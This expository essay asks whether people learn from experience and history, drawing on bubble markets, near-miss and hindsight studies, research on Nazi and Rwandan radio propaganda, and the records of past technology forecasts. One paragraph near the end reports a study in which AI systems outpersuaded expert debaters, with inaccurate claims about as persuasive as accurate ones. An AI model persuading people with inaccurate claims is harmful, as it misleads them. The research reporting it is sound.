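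Experienced traders made the first offer in every mixed market and earned about $2 more than the newcomers. So a group can behave sensibly when only a third of its members have learned from experience, at least if those members can profit from other people's mistakes. A company doctor or safety engineer who knows better than his colleagues can seldom profit from their mistakes.

In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) ran 28 sessions to test whether the traders' learning would carry over when the market changed. Once a group had learned to price the share properly, the researchers put much more cash into the market and made the dividends more uncertain, and the bubbles came back. When groups traded in this harder market from the beginning, bubbles still occasionally appeared in their third session.

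Traders who understood that a share was worth its expected remaining dividends should have coped with the change, because that rule still held. The traders had probably learned only how prices behaved in one particular market. NASA learned a similarly narrow lesson when it made the booster joint safer.

The finding that experience reduces bubbles has replicated fairly well. In 2024 Huber and colleagues retested 17 claims from this field with large samples and found much less mispricing the second time a group traded. FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists this as a successful replication of Hussam and colleagues. But the passage it quotes supports only the benefit of experience, not the more interesting claim that changed conditions bring bubbles back.

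By contrast, *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018) reports that sizeable bubbles kept appearing when each market was repeated three times, both in an experiment where people traded and in one where they only forecast prices. In *Double Bubbles in Assets Markets with Multiple Generations* (Deck, Porter and Smith, 2012), new groups of traders entered a market as older ones left. Prices rose when a generation arrived with fresh cash and fell when one left with its money, although the researchers had trained everyone to work out the share's value and checked that they understood. According to a CFA Institute summary (2014), the traders based their price forecasts partly on prices they had already seen, while the more experienced generations relied more on the share's value. The newcomers at Virginia Tech took over other people's places and brought no extra money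 into the market, which may be why they did less damage.

### Rare events

Traders could learn from crashes because they saw one in most of their first markets. Serious failures of a technology may be too rare for people to learn this way. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening on each trial, about 82 percent of people (0.99^20) will see none in 20 trials, and most of them will worry too little. The other 18 percent will see a rate of at least 1 in 20, five times the true one, and will tend to worry far too much. A person would need roughly 300 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one accident.

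In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues measured how this affects choices in an experiment with 100 students. Half of them read a description of two options, including the probabilities. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but 72 percent of the students who tried the buttons took it, compared with 36 percent of those who read the description.

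The students typically pressed about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. A student who pressed the gamble's button seven times had a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss, and to students who never saw it, the gamble seemed to carry no loss. More presses would have taken only a little more time.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that these unrepresentative samples explained the whole difference between the two groups. Dirk Wulff and colleagues reviewed the later experiments in 2018, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but some difference remained even when people had seen the outcomes in about their true proportions.

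Here, written information made people more careful than experience did, whereas in the bubble experiments it barely helped. Part of the reason is surely how often the bad outcome occurs. Hertwig's readers also got exact probabilities, while King's traders got an account of what had happened to other people. Someone judging a new technology usually has only accounts of that kind.

### Near misses

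People who have never experienced a disaster may still have experienced near misses. In a 2008 paper, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge decisions that lead to a near miss. Participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who was short of time, skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. His decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived only because the spacecraft happened to be well aligned with the sun. Participants rated the manager whose mission survived by luck about as favourably as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

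In another task, people controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather that could wreck it. Everyone had the same figures for the risk, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were much more willing to drive. They didn't dispute the stated probability, but it felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people count a near miss as a success, and so take more risk afterward.

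Feeling safer after surviving a risk is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm has either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of wrecking the rover, and finds the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 30 percent. One safe crossing should lower it to about 24 percent, because safe crossings happen more often if the risk is small. But the participants already knew the probability, so the earlier storms gave them no reason to lower their estimates. A near miss also usually includes evidence that the machine doesn't work as its designers intended, such as a stuck valve or an eroded seal.

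The effect depends on what people notice. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied decisions about hurricanes and floods. People who heard that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms were less inclined to protect it, but this complacency disappeared when the description made clear how close the house had come to being damaged. In later work with Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that people recognised near misses more readily when the organisation stressed safety or the importance of the project. This is encouraging, but it requires somebody to describe the event as an almost-disaster.

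### Munich, Vietnam and the Gulf War

Someone with no experience of a technology may borrow a lesson from another case. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed in 1981 that small hints can be enough to suggest one. He gave political science students at Stanford an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy, which asked the United States for help. Some versions hinted at the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others hinted at Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during that war.

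None of these details was relevant to whether to intervene, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response. When Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to each war, the two groups gave much the same answers, so the hints had apparently influenced the students without their realising it. This part of his evidence comes from one fairly small group of students, so it deserves less confidence than the bubble experiments.

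Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak studied President George Bush's public comparison of Saddam Hussein with Hitler. In early 1991, as the Gulf War began, they asked students in Los Angeles who Bush would be, and which country the United States would be, if Saddam was Hitler. Students who matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt tended to match the United States with the United States of the Second World War, while those who chose Churchill tended to match it with Britain. In a second experiment, students first read a short history of that war, and its emphasis affected which of these answers they gave.

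These students reasoned more carefully than Gilovich's, since they matched whole sets of roles and kept them consistent. But they couldn't use consistency to decide which set was right, because both were coherent. One set cast America as the country that had tried to appease Hitler, and the other as a distant power that joined the war later. Eden and Gaitskell faced the same problem over Suez.

A larger and more recent study, *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), tested whether analogies persuade the public. Its three preregistered survey experiments had 4,444 American participants, who read about a president proposing some action abroad. When he justified it with a historical analogy, their belief that he had chosen the best strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Analogies were more persuasive than an appeal to gut feeling, but no more persuasive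 than other rational justifications such as expert advice.

A president who cites Munich apparently gains about as much support as one who gives any other sensible-sounding reason. Blair and colleagues also mention a Chilean study in which comparing police brutality to the Pinochet dictatorship raised support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it. They warn that analogies could also win support for unwise policies if leaders draw the wrong lessons from history.

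### Hindsight

Anyone who collects past cases already knows how they ended. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing the outcome affects people's judgment. He gave students in Israel a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them would have known about. Some students read no ending, while each of the others read that one of four possible outcomes had happened. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

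Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at about 34 percent on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57 percent. The students also judged the facts that pointed towards the reported ending to be more relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found the bias again.

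The change in relevance matters most for the history of technology. After an accident, the memo that warned of it stands out, even if it was one of fifty on an official's desk at the time. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found the same thing in 1995 with a case about a flood. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution, and three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. A second group received the same evidence but also learned that the city had declined to pay and that the flood had happened. Most of that group called the city negligent. Telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it made no significant difference.

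So histories of ignored warnings probably make those warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The bias should affect false alarms as well, because when a predicted epidemic doesn't happen, the doubters seem to have been obviously right. Documents from the time offer some protection. Henderson's prediction about leaded petrol is on record from 1925, so nobody has to reconstruct what he knew, but a reader today still has to guess how convincing he sounded compared with the filling-station surveys and the naval officer.

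### From students to institutions

The stakes in these experiments were small or imaginary. A student at Virginia Tech could expect to earn about $37 in two and a half hours, and the Mars rover mission was hypothetical. Larger stakes might make people think harder, or they might give managers stronger reasons to believe that all is well. Dillon and Tinsley's study included NASA staff, which partly addresses the objection that only students make these mistakes, but the staff were also judging an imaginary mission.

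The difference in time spans is a more serious limit. The Virginia Tech traders learned and applied their lessons in one afternoon, while the Czech settlers went back to their old habits after a generation. Such an experiment can show that a lesson fails to carry over to new conditions within hours, but it provides very little evidence about forgetting over decades.

Most of these experiments also tested individuals, or groups with no rules or records of their own, and institutions could do better. If a hundred plants each have a 1 percent chance of an accident every year, none of them can learn much from its own record, but an inspector who sees all the reports will see about one accident a year. Pooling reports largely solves the problem of small samples, but it doesn't solve the near-miss problem if each plant reports its lucky escapes as successes. Institutions also face obstacles that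 the experiments leave out, such as the secrecy and fear of punishment that Sagan described among nuclear commanders.

### Experiments on views of AI risk

Writers on AI governance often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that such comparisons appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophic risks, and it lists several ways in which the two technologies differ. Recent experiments mostly do not test how these comparisons affect readers' judgement.

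An informal survey, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, comes fairly close. An argument that treats AI as a second intelligent species raised people's estimates of the danger less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective. The comparison with another species is an analogy, but not with a past technology.

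*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a design that is closer still. The researchers randomly gave AI experts one of four texts: *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's well-known warning about the dangers of technologies, mainly ones other than AI; an AI researcher's summary of fears about AI; a vivid scenario of the near future; or an ordinary magazine article about AI. The texts also differ in author, age and tone, so a difference between the groups wouldn't show that the comparison with other technologies caused it.

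Other researchers have varied the harm or the wording. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. Some of the authors work for organisations that campaign on AI, so an independent replication would be useful. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares packets of articles with and without human-sounding language about AI. It includes another packet, about severe risks, to check whether one reading session can shift opinions at all. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from the American public. People who called AI a "thief" trusted it less, but they may have chosen the metaphor because they already distrusted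 it.

In an experiment on the difference between experience and description, *The As-If Machine* (October 2026) compares a written story about a distant risk with a simulation that an AI system tailors to each reader. The AI supplied the setting and physical detail, and participants supplied the first-person view and the emotion. For the risk of attacks on satellites, the simulation moved policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than the story did, a sizeable effect. For cuts to science funding, the difference was only 0.16, and the simulation's advantage over a placebo was not statistically significant. Neither topic involved a danger from AI. The simulation also can't show how likely the imagined event is, so it could presumably make a false alarm feel close as easily as a real hazard.

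Researchers could test historical analogies directly by giving everyone the same facts about an AI system and varying only the precedent. One group would read about leaded petrol, a second about the swine flu programme, and a third would read about neither. If the researchers chose a risk they had already measured, such as a system's failure rate on a set of tasks, they could also check whether either precedent made people's estimates more accurate.

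## Propaganda, mass movements and what later generations learned

People in politics often try to deceive others about risk, which nobody did in the bubble and near-miss experiments. Pessimists cite the mass movements of the twentieth century as proof that people judge badly when someone is trying to deceive them. Their usual example is Germany, where the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in May 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, despite near-universal literacy and some of the world's best universities. They argue that if educated voters could be deceived like this, nobody can count on people to recognise manipulation. They usually add that later generations forget the harm the deception did and are deceived again.

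Election results alone don't establish the first claim, because some people voted for the Nazis because they agreed with them. The Nazis lied about many things, including why Germany had lost the First World War, but they were open about their hatred of Jews and their contempt for parliament. To measure the effect of propaganda, researchers have to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't. Radio sometimes makes this possible, because hills and distance keep the signal from reaching some places.

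### Radio and the Nazi vote

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared how Nazi support changed in areas with better and worse radio reception, both during the Weimar Republic and under the dictatorship that replaced it. They estimated the strength of the radio signal in each part of the country and used local radio subscription figures to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners.

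In the last years of the Weimar Republic, radio stations carried political news that favoured the government and gave the Nazis very little airtime. The Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations began broadcasting for him. In the campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete, radio helped the Nazis.

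The reversal makes the finding much more convincing than a single comparison would be. If voters in areas with good reception had disliked the Nazis for some other reason, perhaps because more of them lived in cities, they should have gone on disliking them in March. Instead, the effect changed direction within five weeks of the change in control. In those weeks the Reichstag building also burned down, and the police and stormtroopers terrorised the opposition, but that could explain the result only if the intimidation was worse where the radio signal was better.

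Radio doesn't explain how the Nazis became a mass party, though, since they made their largest gains while the stations were working against them. Hitler's speeches don't seem to explain it either. In 2018 Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared places where he had spoken with similar places where he hadn't, across five national elections before the dictatorship. The speeches made almost no difference to the vote, except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign.

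Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts helped them recruit party members. They also led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. According to Adena and colleagues, these effects depended on what listeners already thought. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and had a negative effect in places with little such history, which suggests they put some listeners off.

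### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died in about a hundred days. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called the Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. An international court later convicted the station's founders of instigating genocide.

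Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. He calculated what share of each village could receive RTLM, and counted how many people local courts later prosecuted for violence there. His sample covered 1,065 villages. In simplified form, he estimated:

log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + controls + commune effect

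The last term means that he compared villages only with others in the same commune, a district containing several villages. The controls included each village's distance to the transmitter, altitude and hilliness. After these adjustments, the remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. Villages with better reception did not differ detectably in the other characteristics he could check.

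A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a village's area with reception, about 23 percentage points, raised participation in the violence by 12 to 13 percent. This implies that a village with full reception would have had about two-thirds more participants than one with none. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect.

He estimated that RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10 percent. The share was much larger for the militias than for ordinary civilians.

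| | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individual violence | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |
| Total | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

Of the 22,000 militia members, only about 6,000 joined because their own village had reception. The other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages had it, probably after local leaders who had heard the broadcasts came to recruit them. Yanagizawa-Drott also found some signs that RTLM had more effect where fewer people could read. That is mildly encouraging about education, although the German case shows that literacy alone doesn't protect people from propaganda.

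Even if these numbers are right, they don't measure how many listeners RTLM deceived. The station spread lies about a Tutsi plot, but it also made clear that the new government wanted the killings and would not punish them, which was true. Militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, and some killers later described how much they had gained by looting. A man could join an attack out of greed or fear without believing any of the lies.

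Gordon Danning, who worked for FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech, challenged the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018). His main objection is that a village's reception does not show how much its people listened. In the median village only a tenth of the area had a signal, but people often listened in groups, and many worked on hillsides where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. People in villages with very different reception may therefore have had similar exposure to the broadcasts.

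This criticism of the measure is fair, but it doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is too high. If reception is a noisy measure of listening and the errors are random, the calculation will usually understate the effect. It would overstate the effect only if the errors were correlated with the violence. Danning suggests that such a correlation might begin with terrain, which could have influenced both the predicted signal and where people chose to live, but he doesn't show that this happened.

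He also tested whether reception helps to predict which villages had the most participants. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he reports "almost no difference" between predictions made with and without it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the commune a village belongs to already accounts for 72 percent of the variation in reception. The remaining variation could have a real effect and still add little to a prediction. Hollie Nyseth Brehm found that whole communes with better reception did not have significantly more killing, but this doesn't clearly contradict the original study, which relies on local differences that are lost when whole communes are compared.

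The more serious challenge comes from Scott Straus, who interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them face to face. He also points out that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. He mainly argues that the broadcasts mattered only in a setting that was already violent, and Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* notes that an estimate of their average effect can't disprove this. According to the American Economic Association, the economist Thorsten Rogall studied another part of the campaign, the 50,000 soldiers and militiamen whom the leaders sent around the country to promote the killings. He estimated that each additional one drew roughly seven more civilians into the violence.

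These findings are compatible with an effect of 10 percent, since they allow a large role for other causes. They are much harder to reconcile with the popular idea that a radio station turned peaceful neighbours into killers.

### Hatred that lasted six centuries

When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in 1348–50, many townspeople accused Jews of poisoning the wells and massacred them. In a 2012 paper, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth asked whether these massacres predicted where Germans attacked Jews almost six hundred years later. They compared a few hundred towns that had Jewish communities at the time of the plague. Most of these towns had taken part in the massacres.

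In the 1920s, people attacked Jews in about 8 percent of the towns with a plague-era massacre and about 1 percent of those without one. The towns with a massacre also gave the Nazis more votes in 1928, and their residents wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*. The persistence of this prejudice is surprising, because memories of floods on the Vltava seem to have faded within a generation or so. Families may find it easier to pass on prejudice than caution about floods, because prejudice doesn't require them to give up a convenient place to live.

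The percentages rest on only about twenty attacks in the 1920s. The economist Morgan Kelly described a more general problem with studies of this kind in 2019. Neighbouring towns resemble one another in many ways, so almost any geographic pattern from the past can appear to predict one today. Voigtländer and Voth partly dealt with this by comparing nearby towns, and they found the same pattern in several kinds of behaviour.

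Their data also show that a town's past, though it made violence more likely, was far from decisive. More than 90 percent of the towns with a medieval massacre had no attack in the 1920s. The link was weak or absent in cities that had traded over long distances, such as the northern ports of the Hanseatic League, and in cities that had grown quickly through immigration.

In a second study, published in 2015, Voigtländer and Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans about their attitudes to Jews, and compared people by year of birth. Extreme antisemitic views were two to three times more common among those who had grown up under the Nazis than in the population as a whole. The effect was largest among people from districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

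This is strong evidence that indoctrination can last, since these people had left Nazi schools and youth groups at least fifty years earlier. Old age alone doesn't explain it, because people born before the 1920s were less antisemitic than those who came after them. But few of that oldest group were still alive to answer the survey, and some people may have hidden their opinions.

In the same surveys, however, Germans born after the war were much less antisemitic than those who had gone through Nazi schools. It is harder to say whether they learned this from the past. They may have absorbed what their teachers told them about the Holocaust, or they may simply not have been taught to hate. The difference matters a good deal in judging whether individuals learned, but less in judging whether the country did, because replacing the curriculum and outlawing incitement count as collective learning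 even if most pupils never thought much about the reasons.

### Does remembrance make people more tolerant?

Ceremonies and monuments can help people remember, which is the easiest of the four tests of learning to pass. Remembering may or may not change how they treat others or how they vote.

In 2020, Jonathan Homola, Miguel Pereira and Margit Tavits reported that Germans who lived closer to a former Nazi concentration camp were more hostile to outsiders and more likely to vote for the far right. They thought that people who lived beside a camp in the 1930s and 1940s found it painful to admit that something monstrous was happening there, so they adopted beliefs that justified it and later passed those beliefs on to their children.

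Thomas Pepinsky, Sara Wallace Goodman and Conrad Ziller reanalysed the data and found no consistent link once they accounted for differences between Germany's present-day states. The dispute is about whether this is the right adjustment.

Suppose there are only two states. In the eastern one, people on average live 20 kilometres from a former camp and score 60 on a scale of intolerance. In the western one, they live 60 kilometres away and score 50. Within each state, people near a camp have the same views as everyone else. Across the whole country, people closer to the camps will appear less tolerant, even though distance and tolerance are unrelated within each state.

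The right comparison depends on why the states differ. If the eastern state is less tolerant because of forty years of communist rule, anyone relying on the national comparison would blame the camps for something they didn't cause, and adjusting for states corrects the mistake. But if the camps made people in the east less tolerant, the adjustment removes the effect the researchers want to measure. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the analyst controls for something that happened after the supposed cause and may have resulted from it.

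Homola and colleagues replied that adjusting for Germany's present states risks this bias, because most of those states took shape after 1945. They adjusted instead for the regions that existed before the camps, which the camps could not have affected, and their original result held up. But the old regions can't fully capture what happened after the war. Both adjustments have drawbacks, and the effect of the camps remains an open question.

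Even if Homola and colleagues are right, we can learn little about memorials from their finding. Distance to a camp mainly measures a community's exposure to the camp during the war, and they found that the present use of the sites did not explain the pattern.

Oguzhan Turkoglu, Ruth Ditlmann and Berenike Firestone tested remembrance more directly in a 2023 study of Berlin's *Stolpersteine* ("stumbling stones"), small brass plaques set into the pavement outside the last homes that victims of the Nazis had freely chosen. They matched the place and date of each new stone with results from seven elections between 2013 and 2021. After stones appeared in a polling area, the far-right vote share in the next election was 0.96 percentage points lower on average.

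Following the same areas over time rules out the simplest objection, that the stones are in neighbourhoods that never liked the far right, but not the possibility that those neighbourhoods were already changing. People have to request and pay for the stones, and the arrival of residents who do so could itself lower the far-right vote. An effect of one percentage point would still be quite large for a plaque about ten centimetres across. But a vote against one party doesn't show that people have become better at recognising manipulation, especially by a movement with different targets.

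### Are people really so easy to fool?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to persuade. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to lie. When these checks fail, he thinks, people more often reject something true than accept something false. On this view, propaganda works mostly on people who already lean towards its message, and often gives them a justification for what they wanted to do anyway.

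Much of the evidence fits the view that propaganda mainly persuades people already inclined to agree. Nazi broadcasts backfired where antisemitism had been weak, Hitler's speeches won few votes, and most of Straus's perpetrators joined because someone they knew came to fetch them. The view risks being circular, because one can always say afterwards that anyone who was persuaded must have been inclined to agree. The German radio study avoids this problem because its measure of antisemitism predates the broadcasts.

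Other findings fit Mercier's argument less well. Radio slowed the Nazis' growth under one government and helped them under the next, so at least some voters were open to influence from either side. The effect of Nazi schooling on children is harder to reconcile with his argument. Prejudice at home made the teaching more effective, but a child of six has few settled opinions. The regime also controlled the teachers, the youth groups and the newspapers, so checking a claim against other sources would not have helped much.

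Even if RTLM moved only people who were already half willing, as Mercier's view suggests, it may have added tens of thousands of participants to the Rwandan genocide. And if people support a harmful movement because it suits them, teaching them to spot lies will do less good than advocates of such teaching hope.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion works only on people already inclined to agree. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell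 them apart. But five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Mercier could fairly reply that one conversation with a stranger rarely changes anyone's mind for long, though a campaign could keep talking to people.

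## How accurate past forecasts and alarms about technology were

People can badly misjudge a new technology even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Many of their predictions survive in books, newspapers and medical journals, so we can compare them with what happened. The most familiar predictions are alarms about what an invention would do to people's minds.

### Writing, trains and radio

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, Socrates tells of a god who offers writing to a king of Egypt. The king expects that people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, find the same anxiety about printing, the telephone and the internet. They argue that this record should make us more doubtful of each new prediction of mental decline, but they allow that AI could be different because it can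 replace reasoning.

They also claim that the earlier predictions proved false. That is hard to establish for writing, since nobody tested Athenians' memories before and after it spread. People who can write things down probably do memorise less. If so, the king correctly predicted the effect on memory but overestimated how much it would matter.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain. They imagined an epidemic of "railway madness", whose victims might show no symptoms until they attacked another passenger. Nobody found such an epidemic, but the fear of violent strangers had some basis. British trains had closed compartments with no corridor, and in 1864 a robber killed a banker, Thomas Briggs, in one of them. This fear led to a sensible safety rule in 1868, when Parliament required trains that ran more than 20 miles without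 stopping to give passengers a way to alert the crew.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) explains why alarm returns with each new medium. The number of radios in the United States rose from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared many of them to alcoholics. Orben notes that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays.

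In her account, the cycle begins when a technology takes up a growing share of children's time and adults link it to a social trend that already worries them. Politicians can win credit by taking the children's side, and they ask scientists for answers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in laws restricting comics. Teenage aggression didn't go away, and people have since blamed it on video games, YouTube videos and song lyrics.

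Researchers start almost from nothing with each new technology. They have no shared theory of how media affect people, so findings about radio are of little use to someone studying television. They begin by asking whether the new technology harms children in general, and gradually learn that the answer depends on the child and the content. Researchers were already asking how age and sex changed the effects of films in 1933. By the time researchers have useful answers, the public is worrying about another technology, and other researchers begin again by asking whether that one harms children in general.

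This is a failure of collective learning among researchers, but it doesn't mean that all the alarms are false. Orben mainly objects that the evidence comes too late to guide policy. By then, a harmful technology may be so widespread that restricting it is expensive and disruptive.

### What lists of panics leave out

Leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs also caused alarm, but they don't appear on lists of technology panics because the alarms proved right. A technology panic is widespread alarm out of proportion to the evidence then available, but in practice people apply the label once they know whether the alarm was right. A list made this way will contain almost only false alarms, however often people were right to worry. Its bias is the opposite of that in the "Late lessons" volumes. When Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged false alarms, only four met their standard for a false alarm.

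Some past alarms that people now mock, such as the nineteenth-century fear of electricity, were less foolish than they seem. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died in front of a Manhattan crowd when he touched a telegraph wire that should have carried only a low voltage. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their cables, which was a reasonable response to a real hazard.

These lists show that public alarm is weak evidence of danger. Suppose people panic about every new technology, and one in ten does serious harm. The chance that the next one is harmful is then one in ten, and the panic over it doesn't change that. But a list of nine unfounded panics is no reason to lower the estimate, because estimating the chance requires counting the harmful technologies as well.

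### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed a few million people over the next two decades, but the world's death rate fell, and by 2011 its population had doubled.

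Ehrlich went wrong partly because he expected food production to lag far behind population. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of new high-yielding varieties. He knew about these varieties but doubted they would help enough in time. The world's population growth rate also peaked around the time he was writing. Women then had about five children each on average, and by the end of the century they had fewer than three.

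His view of famine was also too simple. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in the famine year of 1974 than in the years around it, so even a correct forecast of the harvest would not have predicted the famine. Floods had put labourers out of work while prices rose, and they couldn't afford to eat.

Ehrlich's forecast was wrong even if warnings like his prompted the action that prevented the disaster, as defenders sometimes say, because he had said that no programme begun at that point would be enough. India had also imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book. His underlying worry was more reasonable than his dates. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, said in 1970 that the relief it had brought would be temporary unless population growth slowed.

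In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals, adjusted for inflation, would rise by 1990. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Economists later calculated that Ehrlich's side would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900, so the bet is a less decisive refutation than people often assume.

Fears of overpopulation also caused harm. India's government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich had written that the United States should have supported an earlier proposal to sterilise Indian fathers of three or more children, though he wasn't responsible for the 1976–77 campaign.

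### The year-2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Some failed before then. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on checking and repairs. Some commentators predicted that power grids would fail and planes would crash.

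At the start of 2000, the Pentagon briefly lost the ability to process data from some spy satellites, and a date error led a laboratory in Sheffield to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Hardly anything else went badly wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings about the Y2K bug had been a false alarm.

But the night would have been quiet whether the bug was harmless or the programmers had fixed it. The long absence of nuclear war is ambiguous in the same way, though for the bug we can look at places where people did much less to fix it.

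Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain on preparing for the Y2K computer bug, and none had widespread failures. Many small American businesses and schools also did little to prepare and had little trouble. If only the heavy spending had prevented a collapse, these countries and organizations should have had serious failures in January 2000. Their experience suggests that the predictions of collapse were wrong and that much of the spending was unnecessary.

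But the comparison doesn't show that the repairs were useless, because nobody observed what would have happened if no one had fixed anything. Russia relied less on computers, and countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. They could install software that American companies had already corrected, and learn from others which systems didn't need attention. An international centre backed by the United Nations helped to share this information.

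The warning about the bug was sound, and people acted on it, but the forecasts of social collapse were false alarms. Some of the wasted spending was probably unavoidable, because engineers often couldn't tell that a system was safe until they had paid to check it.

### Scoring the experts

Famous failures and lucky escapes can't show how often forecasts are wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts before the outcomes were known, from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and scored them against what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many, and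 famous experts were less accurate than little-known ones.

Technology may be easier to forecast than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites Tetlock's result as a reason to doubt what AI experts say about AI, but notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. Some evidence comes from 100 technical forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), Richard Albright had eight experts judge them and found that fewer than half had come true in time, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications had.

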